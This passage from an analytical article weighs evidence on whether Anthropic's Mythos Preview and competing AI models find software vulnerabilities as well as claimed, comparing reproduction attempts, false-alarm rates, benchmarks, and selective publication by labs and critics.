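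Training on data about older flaws may also have raised scores. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of flaws published before its knowledge cutoff and 13.0% of those published afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test may have included too few recent flaws to detect a real effect. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++, so it does not measure how many logic flaws a model misses.

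### Can smaller models find what Mythos Preview found?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. That reason would be much weaker if cheap public models could already find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they can do much of the work of finding them. His company, AISLE, sells a competing system for finding vulnerabilities.

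Fort tested eight small or inexpensive models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* and Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describe other attempts, which included larger models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The amount of help the models received differed considerably between attempts.

| Test | Help given to the models | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
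|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant function, with background and hints | All eight models found it | One of eight explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The relevant file | Not found | No completely correct answer |
| Vidoc Security | Code in chunks, with a standard review procedure | Found | Found by at least one model |

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort's OpenBSD prompt asked about the arithmetic that caused the flaw. Mythos Preview received no such hint and had to search the whole system. Fort acknowledges that his tests did not cover a full search, but argues that a well-designed system could pick out the right code and then pass it to a cheap model.

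Finding vulnerable code also requires ruling out sound code. After a reader raised the issue, Fort gave six of the models both the vulnerable FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. At that rate, checking 1,000 sound functions would produce about 670 false alarms. Ordinary code might produce fewer, because a repaired function still looks much like a vulnerable one. Fort says that the rest of the system has to catch such errors. That is reasonable, but his original test covered only the easier part of finding vulnerabilities.

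Semgrep's failures are also weak evidence, because it gave each model only eight attempts. A model with a 31% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 5% of the time. Anthropic, by contrast, had run its system on OpenBSD about a thousand times. Vidoc Security succeeded with the same flaw, which suggests that a better procedure can make up for some of the difference between models. But Vidoc got only partial results on the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, so public models did not match all of Anthropic's examples.

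According to the essay, AISLE later built a system that found the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but the company did not claim to have found the OpenBSD one. Fort replies in the comments that AISLE found six more flaws in curl that received CVEs, after Mythos Preview had scanned it and the resulting fix had been made. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview missed real flaws. It doesn't show that a small model is equally capable, because AISLE's product combines several models with other tools, and nobody has shown that the two searches took similar effort.

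Mythos Preview did better in other tests. On ExploitBench, which the essay cites, it took full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. The security company XBOW found it substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially in source code. XBOW's result is more relevant to Schneier's doubt that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run in both tests.

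Differences in tools make the figures harder to compare. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* notes that Mythos was available only through Anthropic's own security system, so the model's score partly reflects that system.

Models whose weights anyone can download may catch up anyway. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that one of them, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind. AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon they will match Mythos Preview, whose abilities improved unusually fast.

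### Who chooses what to publish?

Laboratories choose the targets, decide when to stop and select which successes to describe. A laboratory that broke into two of the 20 programs it attacked could write the same two case studies as one that attacked only two and broke into both. OpenAI's browser and kernel results for Astra do not resolve this problem.

Withholding some results is reasonable because publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But Anthropic prioritises the most serious flaws, so its published findings will tend to look more severe than the full set.

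Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit commercially from dramatic findings, which help advertise their security products. Stenberg called Mythos Preview "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after its scan of curl. The result of that scan is evidence against the strongest claims, but Mozilla's hundreds of fixes support them.

Many of the critics also have something to sell. AISLE and Semgrep compete for customers who want to find vulnerabilities, and according to the essay, Schneier, who cited Fort's work, is apparently an adviser to AISLE. Press coverage also exaggerated the criticism. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, is much stronger than Fort's results justify. Commercial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

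Publishing failures makes it much harder to report results selectively. Irregular gave results for all 226 FrontierCyber challenges, most of which Astra failed. It also reported that Astra scored 52% on tests of evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A company interested only in dramatic improvements could have left out that result. However, Irregular worked with OpenAI, and it did not publish the hours spent or the technical details of the new flaws.

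Public vulnerability records provide a check that the laboratories don't control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* counted high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations. The totals were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase is strong evidence that something changed, but organisations were also using other models and searching harder, and not every flaw they find internally gets a CVE.

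In *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort uses public credits to argue that his company matches or beats Anthropic on several projects. He acknowledges that both companies may have findings they can't yet publish, so his comparison also depends on which projects each company searched and how quickly the maintainers published fixes.
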